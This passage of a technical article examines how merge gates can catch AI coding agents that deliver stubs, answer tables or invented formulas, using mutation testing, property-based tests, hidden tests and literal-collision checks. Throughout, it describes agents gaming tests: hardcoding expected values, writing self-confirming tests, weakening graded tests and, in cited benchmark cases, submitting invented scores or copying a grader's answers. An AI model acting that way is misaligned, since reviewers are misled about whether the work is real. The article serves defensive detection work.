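Changing one operator imitates a slip. *Extreme mutation*, which Niedermayr and colleagues introduced in 2016, is closer to what an agent does when it writes a stub, because it removes everything the function does. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, describe a version for Java that works roughly like this:

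1. Run the tests and record which methods they execute. Skip all the others.
2. Delete the body of one method. If the method returns nothing, the empty body is its only mutant.
3. If the method returns a value, create mutants that return fixed values of the right type, such as true and false, 0 and 1 for whole numbers, or 0.0 and 0.1 for decimals.
4. Run the tests on each mutant separately.
5. If no test fails on any of them, report the method as *pseudo-tested*.

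The first step excludes any function that the tests replace with a mock, because its real body never runs.

Suppose the agent delivers the correct one-line `shipping_quote` and writes a single test for it:

```python
def test_quote():
    assert shipping_quote(2, "10115") > 0
```

This test fails on the mutant that returns 0.0 but passes on the one that returns 0.1. Because the test detects one mutant, the function isn't pseudo-tested. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (Betka and Wagner, 2021) calls such cases *partially tested*. A gate that looks for stubs should report them too, because this test would pass even if the function returned a price of ten cents for every parcel.

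The result also depends on which fixed values the tool tries:

| Replacement body | Test for a positive price | Only the 2 kg test (7.90) | Both price tests (7.90 and 13.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 0.0` | fails | fails | fails |
| `return 0.1` | passes | fails | fails |
| `return 7.90` | passes | passes | fails |

With only the 2 kg test, both standard mutants fail and the function looks well tested, although the bare constant would have passed. A gate can close this gap by also trying every expected value that appears in the tests. In Python, a short function can produce the mutants:

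```python
import ast

def with_constant_body(source, name, value):
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef) and node.name == name:
            node.body = [ast.Return(ast.Constant(value))]
    return ast.unparse(ast.fix_missing_locations(tree))
```

The gate writes the result into a temporary copy of the project and runs the tests once for each value. No constant can pass both price tests, but the answer table and the invented formula do, and extreme mutation doesn't try function bodies like those.

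### What the Java studies found

Extreme mutation needs far fewer mutants than ordinary mutation testing. *Descartes* (Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry, 2018) presents an open-source tool for it that plugs into PITest, a mutation testing program for Java, and compares the tool with Gregor, PITest's default engine. On Spoon, a library for analysing Java code, Descartes took just under two and a half hours and Gregor took almost 57 hours. Users can also choose the values that Descartes makes methods return, so a Java team could add 7.90 to the list.

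The tool is less thorough in exchange. On the image library SCIFIO, the tests killed 94% of the extreme mutants but only 48% of the ordinary ones. The extreme mutants are the ones that matter for catching complete stubs.

In the larger study, Vera-Pérez and colleagues ran Descartes on 21 open-source projects. Of the 28,808 methods that the tests executed and it analysed, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested. The share ranged from 1% to 46% between projects, and even projects with very thorough tests had some. Niedermayr and colleagues had earlier found a range of 6% to 53%.

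For example, a class in Apache Commons IO, a file-handling library, was supposed to send the same data to two outputs, and its test checked that the outputs matched. With the body of the `write` method removed, both outputs were empty, so they still matched. The project accepted a fix that compares each output with the expected data.

Developers from three of the projects looked at 101 pseudo-tested methods and considered only 30 worth the effort of writing better tests.

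Betka and Wagner found similar results in a case study of a Java project from the semiconductor industry. The project had more than 11,000 unit tests, yet 291 of its 2,041 methods (14%) were pseudo-tested. Of the 25 they examined closely, eight had tests without any assertions, three had good tests that missed something, and 14 did side jobs such as logging that the tests weren't meant to check. An agent could have replaced any of the 25 with an empty body without failing a test, but an empty logging method may not be worth blocking a merge over.

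Betka and Wagner interviewed two developers, who both said they would probably not fix such a method if they learned about it during code review. They would rather get the warning while writing the tests. Two people are a very small sample, but when an agent writes the tests, the gate can easily meet this preference by returning the surviving mutants to the agent before review starts.

The running time is also manageable if the gate mutates only the changed functions. In Betka and Wagner's study, a normal test run took 12 seconds, and extreme mutation of the whole project took 13 minutes. A pull request with ten new functions and two mutants each would need 20 test runs, or about four minutes at 12 seconds per run.

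These projects predate coding agents, so the percentages don't show how often an agent's tests would accept a stub.

### When the function is already the mutant

The whole body of the payment check `signature_is_valid` is `return True`. Extreme mutation creates two mutants of it, one that returns `True` and one that returns `False`. A test with a genuine signature kills the `False` mutant. No test can kill the `True` mutant, because it is identical to the delivered code.

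Equivalent mutants are a nuisance in most mutation testing. Vera-Pérez and colleagues leave out empty methods and methods that return a literal constant because developers would see them as false alarms. In a merge gate, however, an equivalent extreme mutant means the agent may have delivered a stub that passes the tests. If the change added such methods, the tool should list them separately instead of silently skipping them.

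By trying to kill the mutant, the developer also finds the substitution. The obvious missing test gives the function a forged signature and expects it to return false. That test fails on both the mutant and the delivered code.

This signal is easily lost when the stub and the mutants return different constants. If the stub returns 7.90 and the standard mutants return 0.0 and 0.1, a test that expects 7.90 kills both mutants, and the report shows a well-tested function. To avoid this, the tool has to check whether the body is a single return of a literal, whatever the value. Static rules for constant returns look for the same form, but mutation testing also shows that the tests ran the function and passed.

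The signal doesn't prove anything by itself. `supports_refunds` also returns a constant, and it is correct if the carrier gives no refunds.

### Reverting the whole change

The coarsest form of mutation reverts the entire code change. The gate runs the new tests against the old code and checks that they fail. If they pass, they don't depend on anything the agent changed in the code.

With Git, the most common version-control system, this takes three commands:

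```
git worktree add ../before $(git merge-base main HEAD)
cp -r tests ../before/
cd ../before && python -m pytest tests/test_shipping.py
```

The first command creates a second folder with the project as it was before the change. The second copies the new tests into it, and the third runs them there. This requires one extra test run, whereas ordinary mutation testing may need thousands.

The check works best for changes to existing functions. Suppose `shipping_quote` ignores a surcharge for islands, and an agent reports that it has fixed the problem and added a test. If the new test also passes on the old code, it doesn't test the surcharge.

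This form of the check is almost worthless for a new function. The old code has no `shipping_quote`, so the test file's import fails even if the tests contain no assertions. Pytest, the test runner used here, exits with code 1 when tests ran and some failed, and with code 2 when an error such as a failed import stopped it from loading them. A gate should count only code 1 as passing this check. For new functions, it can keep the name and inputs and replace only the body, which is extreme mutation again.

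Good tests can fail the revert check when an agent reorganises code without changing its behaviour, because they should pass both before and after the change. The gate therefore needs an exception for such changes, and a person should confirm that it applies.

Like the Qwen Team's validation of training tasks, the revert check also accepts any substitution that gives the expected answers.

### How strong model-written tests are

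Language models can write tests with high mutation scores for small pieces of code. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) gave ten model configurations the source code of 100 Python classes. With the researchers' own prompt, the average scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2%, compared with 88.3% for tests written by people.

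These results don't show that the models write better tests than people do, because the researchers scored a suite only if mutation testing ran to completion. The human tests met that condition for 82 classes. The best score, from DeepSeek Reasoner, covers only seven, and those may have been easy ones. Line coverage was a poor guide to the mutation score. It was close to 100% for most configurations, and the correlation between the two was only 0.11.

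Models do much worse when they have to write tests from a specification. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to write a complete test suite from a detailed description of a command-line program, without access to the program itself. The benchmark contains 165 programs with an average of 74 mutants each, and every mutant breaks one requirement. In a separate task, the agents wrote the programs from the same descriptions.

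| Agent's model | Mutants killed | Tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

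The stronger agents mostly understood the specifications, since their own programs passed around 90% of the reference tests, but their test suites still missed about half or more of the faults. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the working program to try out raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

Tests often ran the right command but checked too little. For example, one program could generate completion scripts for several command shells, and a mutant produced a script for the wrong shell. Claude Opus 5's test ran that command but checked only that the script was long and contained some command names, so the mutant survived.

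These scores aren't comparable with the 90% for Python classes, because Egashira and colleagues refined their mutants until few reference tests could kill them. 73% of the mutants fail exactly one test. A stub that returns a constant for every input would be much easier to catch. The mutants are closer to partly finished work, such as a search command that accepts two files but reads only the first.

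The specifications were also far more detailed than most requests to an agent. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped from 25.5% to 4.0% when it had to work from the developers' own documentation. An agent given two sentences about shipping prices can't be expected to write a thorough test suite from them.

### Whether the score predicts real bugs

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch real mistakes. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, checked this with 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a corrected version. Eleven language models, two of them in two modes, wrote about 100,000 tests. A bug counted as detected if a test passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

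When the models had seen the corrected code, those with higher average mutation scores also detected more bugs (a correlation of 0.86, from only 13 data points). Branch coverage, which records whether the tests take both sides of each decision, correlated with bug detection equally strongly.

Within a single model, mutation scores were only weakly related to the number of bugs detected. The researchers repeatedly sampled 100 methods and one model's tests for them, and the tests in higher-scoring samples didn't detect many more bugs. A team could therefore use mutation scores to choose between models, but has less reason to believe that a pull request scoring 90% is safer than one scoring 80% from the same agent. The experiment also used models that are well behind current ones, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

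When the model saw the buggy code, coverage no longer predicted whether the tests would detect the bug, and Zhao and colleagues considered mutation testing "not applicable". Mutation testing needs tests that pass on the existing code, but a test that exposes the bug fails on that code. Removing the failing tests to get a valid score would therefore remove the tests that expose the bug.

In one of their examples, a Java method was supposed to report that two pieces of text are equal even if the program stores them in different ways. The buggy version returned false for "abc" stored in two different ways. A model shown this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, false, but the same model's test required true when it was shown the corrected version.

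### Asking a model to kill the survivors

Each surviving mutant shows a specific gap in the tests, so a team can give a model the list of survivors and ask for tests that close those gaps. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measured how well this works, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. One model writes the first tests. A *critic* model then receives the surviving mutants and writes tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. The mutation tool determines which mutants are killed, so no model judges another's tests.

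In the main experiment, the critic started from 20 initial test sets, five for each of four Python modules, two of which came from Otterson's own projects. It killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%. The interval is wide because there were only four modules.

In that experiment, a critic from another company killed about 18 percentage points more of the surviving mutants, but one of the 20 repetitions accounts for much of the gap. An earlier analysis had found an overwhelming difference between the two critics, but almost all of it came from an output limit that cut off one model's longer replies. It seems too early to choose a critic based on which company made it.

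The loop could make a weak test for `shipping_quote` stricter. If the agent submitted the correct one-line function with a test that checks only for a positive price, the critic would detect that `return 0.1` also passes and could add a test that compares the result with a recorded price. Replacing the function with a constant would then probably break the build.

But the loop can't expose a substitution that is already in the code. Otterson removes each new test that fails on the existing code, on the assumption that the test is wrong. Suppose the existing code uses the invented formula. Even if the critic had the carrier's real price for a 7 kg parcel and wrote a test for it, the test would fail and the loop would delete it.

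### A perfect score for an invented price

Consider the invented formula again:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    island_fee = 4.00 if postcode in ISLAND_POSTCODES else 0.00
    return round(6.70 + 0.60 * weight_kg + island_fee, 2)
```

Suppose a tool creates eight mutants by changing each of the four prices and each of the four operators: `in`, `*` and the two plus signs. The two recorded prices kill six of them. The other two mutants raise the island fee from 4.00 to 5.00 and subtract the fee instead of adding it. Both survive because neither parcel goes to an island, so the fee is zero in both tests. The mutation score is 6/8, or 75%.

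At this point, the surviving mutants help the reviewer because both concern an island fee that the task never mentioned. The reviewer might ask where the 4.00 came from. The answer table's default price of 9.90 is a similar clue, since it can change without failing a test because both tests use entries in the table. In the silent fallback, the tests never reach the error handler, so any mutant there survives.

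Now the gate asks the agent to improve the score, and the agent adds one test:

```python
def test_island_quote():
    assert shipping_quote(2, "27498") == 11.90
```

The postcode belongs to the island of Heligoland. The test kills both surviving mutants and raises the score to 100%, but the agent got 11.90 from its own formula, not from the carrier. The higher score makes the substitution look more trustworthy, and the clue about the island fee is gone.

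The new test also makes the formula harder to replace. If a developer later connects the real carrier and it charges 14.50 for Heligoland, the build fails, and the developer may conclude that the new code is wrong.

A simpler stub that just returns 7.90 scores 100% from the start if the only test expects that value. Its one mutant changes the number, so the test kills that mutant.

Instructions meant to produce strong tests can make a stub harder to detect. Al-Ahmad and colleagues, for example, prompt for tests that fail if any constant in the code changes. This is good advice for correct code, but when the code is a stub, it amounts to asking for tests that treat the stub's constant as correct.

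The score is therefore only as reliable as the source of the expected values. The 7.90 and 13.90 in the original tests come from the carrier, while the 11.90 comes from the code it is supposed to check. A mutation tool doesn't distinguish between them. A gate can calculate the score using only tests that the agent neither wrote nor edited, and show the reviewer the expected values from the other tests. In this example, the reviewer would only need to trace the 11.90.

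## Property-based tests against fixed answers

In a *property-based test*, the programmer states a rule that must hold for every valid input instead of listing expected prices, and a library generates inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. An agent can hardcode the prices of two parcels but not of every parcel the library might generate, so these tests can help catch hardcoded answers. How well they work depends on the rule, because a function that always returns the same price satisfies many sensible rules.

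### Generator, property and shrinking

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe the method with a short formula:

for every input *x*: if pre(*x*), then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here *f* is the function under test. The precondition pre(*x*) determines which inputs are valid, such as parcels from 1 to 30 kg. *P* is the *property*, the rule that relates an input to its output. Trying every input would usually take too long, so a *generator* draws a sample. Hypothesis, the most popular Python library for such tests, draws 100 inputs by default.

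For the shop, a plausible property is that a heavier parcel never costs less than a lighter one to the same postcode:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

postcodes = st.sampled_from(["20095", "10115", "80331", "27498"])

@st.composite
def two_weights(draw):
    light = draw(st.integers(1, 29))
    heavy = draw(st.integers(light + 1, 30))
    return light, heavy

@given(two_weights(), postcodes)
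def test_heavier_never_costs_less(weights, postcode):
    light, heavy = weights
    assert shipping_quote(light, postcode) <= shipping_quote(heavy, postcode)
```

The generator `two_weights` draws the heavier weight after the lighter one, so every pair is in the right order. The Hypothesis documentation describes this pattern for inputs that depend on each other. In this test, the correct function needs a client that can price any parcel, so the two recorded prices are no longer enough. This example assumes that the carrier runs a test server that can do this.

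Now suppose the agent delivered the answer table, and the library happens to draw 12 kg, 27 kg and postcode 80331. The function returns the memorised 13.90 for the lighter parcel and the default of 9.90 for the heavier one, so the test fails. The library then *shrinks* the failing input, which means that it tries simpler values and keeps each change that still makes the test fail:

1. It lowers 27 kg to 13 kg. The test still fails, so it keeps the change.
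2. It lowers 12 kg to 11 kg. Both parcels now cost 9.90 and the test passes, so it goes back to 12.
3. It replaces 80331 with 20095. Both parcels cost 9.90 again, so it goes back to 80331.

In the final report, a 12 kg parcel costs more to send to 80331 than a 13 kg parcel. This is more useful than the original failure because the 12 kg parcel to 80331 is one of the two parcels in the agent's tests. A price that drops right next to a tested input strongly suggests that the function contains a table of fixed answers.

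### Leaving the table without breaking the rule

That draw was lucky, because the property fails only if the lighter parcel is the memorised 12 kg to 80331, or if the pair is 1 kg and 2 kg to 10115, where the memorised price of 7.90 is below the default. If the library draws every value uniformly, the chance of hitting one of these cases is about 0.9% in one run and about 59% in 100 runs. With 1,000 postcodes instead of four, the chance in 100 runs falls to about 0.4%.

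Suppose a function hardcodes the answers for 5 of 1,000 possible inputs and returns a default of 9.90 for the rest. A uniformly random input falls outside the hardcoded set with probability 995/1,000, or 99.5%, so almost every draw in a large property-based test checks only the default. Such a draw fails the test only if the property is false for the default. If the property is that prices are positive, 9.90 always passes.

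Course slides from Princeton University show the same trick in an `add` function that hardcodes the sums of five pairs of numbers and returns 4 for every other pair. A test that `add(x, y)` equals `add(y, x)` passes for almost every pair because both calls return 4, but a test that adding zero to a number returns that number fails for almost every number.

What matters, then, is how often a draw breaks the property. If *d* is that probability and the test makes *n* independent runs, the chance of catching the substitution is

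1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

For "prices are positive", *d* is 0, so more runs won't help. If the default is wrong everywhere outside the table, *d* is about 99.5% for "the price equals the carrier's", and the first run will almost certainly fail.

Real libraries don't draw inputs uniformly, so these figures are only a guide. For example, Hypothesis has generated powers of 2 more often since a January 2026 release, so it is more likely to try a 2 kg parcel.

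### Properties that constants pass or break

The bare constant passes any test that checks whether a price is a number, is positive, is below 100 euros or stays the same when the function runs twice. It also passes the test above, because 7.90 is never less than 7.90. A constant function also satisfies mathematical properties such as *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*y*, *x*). *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) includes both among the suggestions in its prompt for a testing agent.

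A property-based test can miss a stub if the property is too weak. For example, if a test of a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, a stub that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list is in order. The test also has to check that the output contains exactly the elements of the input.

A program that does almost nothing can obey every rule about what it must never do, just as a correct program can. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, ran into this problem in an air traffic control simulator, so each of its property suites must include at least one rule of another kind, such as that an event happens exactly once.

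Four kinds of property can expose a constant:

- **Outputs must differ.** Maaz and colleagues' agent tested a function in a cloud tool that computes a short code, or hash, for each item. Different items should get different codes, but every list got the same one. The cause was an ordinary bug, in which the program sorted the list and then used the sorting function's empty return value.
- **A round trip must restore the input.** The agent also tested a function that cuts a dictionary into chunks. Joined together, the chunks should give back the original, but the function returned the first chunk over and over.
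- **The output must agree with a reference.** The reference can be an older version, a slower but simpler implementation or another program.
- **Two related calls must compare in a known way.** Such a rule is a *metamorphic relation*. It lets a programmer test a function without knowing the right answer for any single input.

A metamorphic relation helps detect a hardcoded answer only if it requires the two outputs to differ. The sine function satisfies sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*), but so does a stub that always returns 0. In tests of programs that serve language models, Naziri and colleagues describe relations that require equal outputs and relations that require different ones. A model's response must stay the same when the server handles other requests at the same time, and must change when the server applies different fine-tuned weights. A server that always returned the same sentence would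 pass the first test but fail the second.

For the shop, the carrier's price list might show that 30 kg always costs more than 1 kg. The relation is then `shipping_quote(1, postcode) < shipping_quote(30, postcode)`, and the versions of the function fare as follows:

| Property | Marked stub and bare constant | Answer table | Invented formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price is a positive number | pass | passes | passes |
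| The same parcel costs the same twice | pass | passes | passes |
| A heavier parcel never costs less | pass | fails, but only on rare draws | passes |
| 30 kg costs more than 1 kg | fail | fails | passes |
| The price equals the carrier's | fail | fails | fails |

The silent fallback passes every row as long as the carrier responds. The fourth row needs care because correct code for a shop that charges a flat rate would also fail it. The relation between weight and price has to come from the price list or the task, not from an assumption that heavy parcels should cost more.

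Property tests are good at detecting small faults. Ravi and Coblenz ran mutation testing on 40 projects for *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (2025) and found that the average property test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. Unit tests still detected more mutants in total, 1,365 against 467 according to Canedo's summary of the experiment, because the projects had many more unit tests.

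These results are a poor guide for choosing properties to detect stubs. Tests that check types were among the three most effective categories in the experiment, which were over 19 times as effective as the remaining ones. A changed operator can easily make a function crash or return the wrong type, but a stub that returns 7.90 runs without crashing and returns the right type.

A team can easily check whether its property tests fail when a function returns a constant. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) evaluates each test on *property mutants*, versions of a function that a model deliberately wrote to violate the property. The replacement function bodies from extreme mutation serve the same purpose for stubs. If all the property tests still pass when `shipping_quote` returns 7.90 for every input, the suite needs another property.

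### A stub behind a rare branch

So far the substitution has covered the whole function. An agent can also implement the common case and leave a fixed answer in a corner:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    if postcode in ISLAND_POSTCODES:
        return 11.90
    return CarrierClient().price(weight_kg, postcode)
```

Suppose one draw in 1,000 produces an island postcode, and the test that compares 1 kg with 30 kg fails whenever that happens. The chance of finding the stub in 100 runs is

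1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

The test would therefore pass about nine times out of ten. For a 95% chance of failing, it needs almost 3,000 runs, which is quick for a short calculation but slow for a function that calls a server twice per run.

Running more inputs often helps little. Ravi and Coblenz varied the number of inputs and found that the first 20 exposed 76% of the mutants their tests ever detected. Most faults in that experiment were either easy for the tests to trigger or impossible for them to detect.

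If a targeted generator takes half of its draws from a list of island postcodes, each run has a 0.5 probability of reaching the stub, and 100 runs are practically certain to find it. Alternatively, Hypothesis' *API Reference* documents an `@example` marker for inputs that the library always tries before random ones. Marking one island postcode this way is enough to find this stub.

The list of islands should come from the carrier if possible. A generator that uses `ISLAND_POSTCODES` from the shop's code will reach this branch, but it will never test an island that the agent left off the list.

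**Coverage guidance** lets a tool search for rare branches automatically. The tool records which branches each input executes, keeps any input that reaches a new one, and makes variations of it, so later attempts start closer to the unexplored code. This works best when several conditions lead to the stub one after another, because the tool can get past them one at a time. If the stub is behind a check for one exact postcode, a simple tool may have to guess all five digits at once. Tools such as JQF, Zest and FuzzChick combine coverage guidance with property-based testing.

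To catch a stub, a test must reach its branch and check a property that the stub violates. *Etna* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing generators, cautions that higher coverage doesn't always lead to better bug finding. In Naziri and colleagues' experiments, specialised testing tools for compilers and databases reached more branches than model-written tests did, but most of those tools checked only for crashes. The island stub returns a believable price instead of crashing, so without such a property the tool will mark the branch as covered and report no bug.

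Agents often get the generator wrong when they write these tests. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and chosen so that generic random inputs almost never trigger them. Agents had the documentation and the faulty library, and had to write Hypothesis tests that failed because of a bug and passed once it was fixed. When instructed to write property tests, nine models running in the same agent framework found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, depending on the model.

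In a sample of the misses, two mistakes accounted for 31% each. Some agents drew values from too narrow a range. Others used the library's `assume` command, which discards unwanted inputs, to throw away exactly the ones that triggered the bug. In the shop's test, that line might look like this:

```python
assume(postcode not in ISLAND_POSTCODES)
```

An agent could, in good faith, add a filter that excludes island parcels after one made the test fail. The test would then pass on any number of inputs without ever running the stub. Reviewers of an agent-written property test should read its ranges and filters before its assertion.

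The wording of the request also affects how many bugs a model finds. When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 only for a test that fails, it found 39.3% of the bugs, mostly because it stopped after the first one in each problem. With the full instructions, it found 81.2%. Essentially all of that gain came from telling it to use Hypothesis and to cover the whole documented specification. A list of property types added almost nothing for this model, but it helped some weaker ones.

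### Bugs that model-written properties have found

In 2025, Maaz and colleagues ran an agent built on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read each module, looked for properties claimed in the code or its documentation, wrote tests for them and examined every failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56.

Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of these reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The sample came from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 may be lower. Of the 21 reports with the top score, 18 were valid.

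The invalid reports show that a model can wrongly guess which properties the code was meant to have, a weakness that also matters for stubs. In one case, the agent assumed from the name and parent class of `LookupDict` that it should behave like an ordinary dictionary, which the maintainers had never intended.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property tests with ordinary example tests on 16 small programming problems, chosen because their standard solutions had bugs in unusual cases. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote both kinds of test. Each kind caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they caught 13.

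One of the bugs that only the example tests caught affected zero and negative numbers. The property tests missed it because their generators produced only numbers from 1 upwards. In another problem, the property tests used inputs up to 100 and exposed a function that became far too slow, while the example tests stopped at 35. Sixteen problems are too few to say which kind is better, but using both seems sensible. The researchers had first removed faulty tests, including 48 of the 468 example tests and 7 of the 146 property tests. A merge gate couldn't do this without a person to judge the tests.

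The most recent of these studies, reported by Naziri and colleagues in October 2026, tested a wider range of software. They gave Maaz's agent a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and ran it on ten programs from five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and servers for language models. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that other people had filed after the model's training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected three, and the other 68 are still waiting for an answer.

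Filtering did a lot to keep the number of rejections low. A model discarded false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Of 30 unfiltered failures they examined from a separate run, only nine were real bugs. A gate that blocked a merge whenever a model-written property failed would probably block a lot of correct code.

Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it includes an assertion about the correct results. This is encouraging for detecting stubs, which also produce wrong results.

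None of these studies measures how well property tests detect substitutions. They count bugs of every kind, most of them subtle ones in mature software that thousands of people use. A stub that ignores its inputs gives wrong answers far more often than such a bug, so a suitable property might expose it within a few runs. But mature software also has documentation that predates the agent's work, and in Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the properties came from documentation and 14% from code. A new function in a pull request may have no description apart from the one its author just wrote.

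### Why the invented formula passes its own properties

Suppose the agent now writes property tests for its invented formula, `6.70 + 0.60 * weight_kg` plus 4.00 for islands. It reads the function and comes up with three rules:

- No parcel costs less than 6.70.
- Each additional kilogram adds 0.60.
- An island parcel costs 4.00 more than a mainland parcel of the same weight.

Apart from tiny rounding differences, all three properties hold for every input because each is a logical consequence of the formula. No generator can find a counterexample, however many runs it makes or how well it targets rare branches. "Passed on 10,000 random parcels" therefore shows only that the agent described its own code correctly, though it sounds like strong evidence that the prices are right.

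Canedo measured the effect of this in the air traffic simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped loop, and a property test checked the loop's width with a tolerance of 6%. A deliberate fault lowered a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank the turns by 24%. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width from the simulated aircraft's actual speed, so the fault changed the expected and measured widths by the same amount.

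When Canedo took the expected speed from the published flight procedure instead, the tests killed 8 more of the module's 46 mutants, with no change to the simulator. In the reverse experiment, Canedo made a previously independent test depend on the code it was checking, and the test no longer killed 4 of 19 mutants. Canedo had predicted both effects, but only one author tested them, on one system, so the size of the loss could be quite different elsewhere.

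A docstring that the agent added with the formula is no better as a source of properties, because a second model could derive the same three rules from it and correctly label them as coming from the documentation. As with other context, the properties should come from text that existed before the change.

For `shipping_quote`, the task itself supplies a better property. The function should return whatever the carrier replies. A test can check this without knowing a single real price if the generator draws the reply as well:

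```python
from unittest.mock import patch

@given(st.integers(1, 30), postcodes, st.integers(100, 9999))
def test_quote_is_the_carriers_reply(weight, postcode, cents):
    with patch("shop.quotes.CarrierClient") as client:
        client.return_value.price.return_value = cents / 100
        assert shipping_quote(weight, postcode) == cents / 100
        client.return_value.price.assert_called_once_with(weight, postcode)
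```

In each run, a mock replaces the carrier's client and returns a random price between 1.00 and 99.99 euros. The correct one-liner returns that price. The invented formula fails almost immediately, and the library would probably shrink the failure to a 1 kg parcel for which the mock returned 1.00 and the function returned 7.30. The bare constant and the answer table fail in the same way. The last line checks that the function passed the right weight and postcode to the client, so a function that swaps them fails too.

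The silent fallback still passes because this mock always returns a response. A second test can make the mock raise an error and require `shipping_quote` to raise one too. This test needs no random inputs, only one parcel for which `FakeCarrierClient` has a recorded price.

Both tests replace `CarrierClient` with a mock, so neither checks that the class works. If the agent wrote that class in the same change and its `price` method returns a fixed number, both tests still pass. To expose the stub, a test has to use the real client and let it contact the carrier.

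## Hidden tests and audits that write new tests for each change

The answer table exists only because the agent could read the tests. The test file contains both parcels and both prices, and copying them takes less work than connecting the carrier. The agent can do this without planning to, because the test runner prints the input and the expected price when a test fails, and an agent that fixes one failure at a time can end up with a special case for each.

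*Held-out tests* close this route. The team keeps some tests where the agent can't read them, and the merge gate runs them after the agent has finished. Suppose the carrier quotes 9.50 for a 7 kg parcel to Hamburg. The marked stub and the bare constant return 7.90, the answer table returns 9.90 and the invented formula returns 10.90, so one held-out test for that price exposes all four. The silent fallback passes because the test supplies a client that responds.

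The agent must not be able to see the held-out test's expected answer. `FakeCarrierClient` contains the recorded prices, so if someone adds the Hamburg price there, the agent can look it up. The held-out test should include its own recording instead. The gate also shouldn't send the full failure message back to the agent, because the agent may then add the Hamburg price to its hardcoded table as a third row.

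*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) shows that hidden recalculation can catch invented results but miss copied answers. The benchmark's grader recalculates the correct results outside the agent's sandbox. In one task, an agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the visible checking script, worked out that the script never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented scores. The submission passed the visible checks but failed the hidden recalculation. In another task, an agent found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. Recalculation couldn't catch this because the answers were right, and the copying was detectable only from the log of opened files. The 13 models exploited the tasks in 0% to 13.9% of runs, but these rates cover every kind of exploit, including tampering and leaked answers.

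Agents can also weaken the tests they can see. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent from Microsoft Research whose grading system restores any edited tests before scoring. A pattern search flagged 21.3% of the agent's attempts as suspicious, and a majority vote of language models confirmed 2.5% as attempted hacks. Most of these hacks tried to weaken a graded test, and none worked. Restoring the tests doesn't protect against an answer table, though, because the table is in the production code.

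### Shared values and altered inputs

Two quick checks look directly for an answer table. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its instructions for an auditing agent used to find wrong solutions on coding benchmarks.

The *literal collision* check collects the numbers and strings in the new code, collects those in the tests, and lists the ones that appear in both:

```python
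import ast

def literals(source):
    return {node.value for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
            if isinstance(node, ast.Constant)}

def collisions(new_code, test_code):
    return literals(new_code) & literals(test_code)
```

For the shop, the results look like this:

| Version | Values shared with the two tests |
|---|---|
| Marked stub, bare constant | 7.90 |
| Answer table | 2, "10115", 7.90, 12, "80331", 13.90 |
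| Invented formula | 2 |
| Silent fallback | none |

Somebody has to judge each match. In the invented formula, the 2 is the number of decimal places for rounding, while in the tests it is a weight, so this match is a coincidence. Zeros, empty strings and standard error messages also often match. A shared value is harmless if the task specifies it, for example if 7.90 appears in the request as the flat rate. The answer table is different because it shares whole rows with the tests, with each input next to its expected output.

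An agent can unintentionally defeat the check by loading the prices from a data file, because the Python code then contains none of them. The gate should therefore search new data files too.

The other check, *input perturbation*, takes an input that the code seems to treat specially and changes it slightly. The answer table returns a charge of 13.90 for 12 kg to postcode 80331, but falls back to the default of 9.90 if the weight changes to 11 or 13 kg, or the postcode to neighbouring 80333. Perturbation starts from the special input, which random property-based tests rarely hit.

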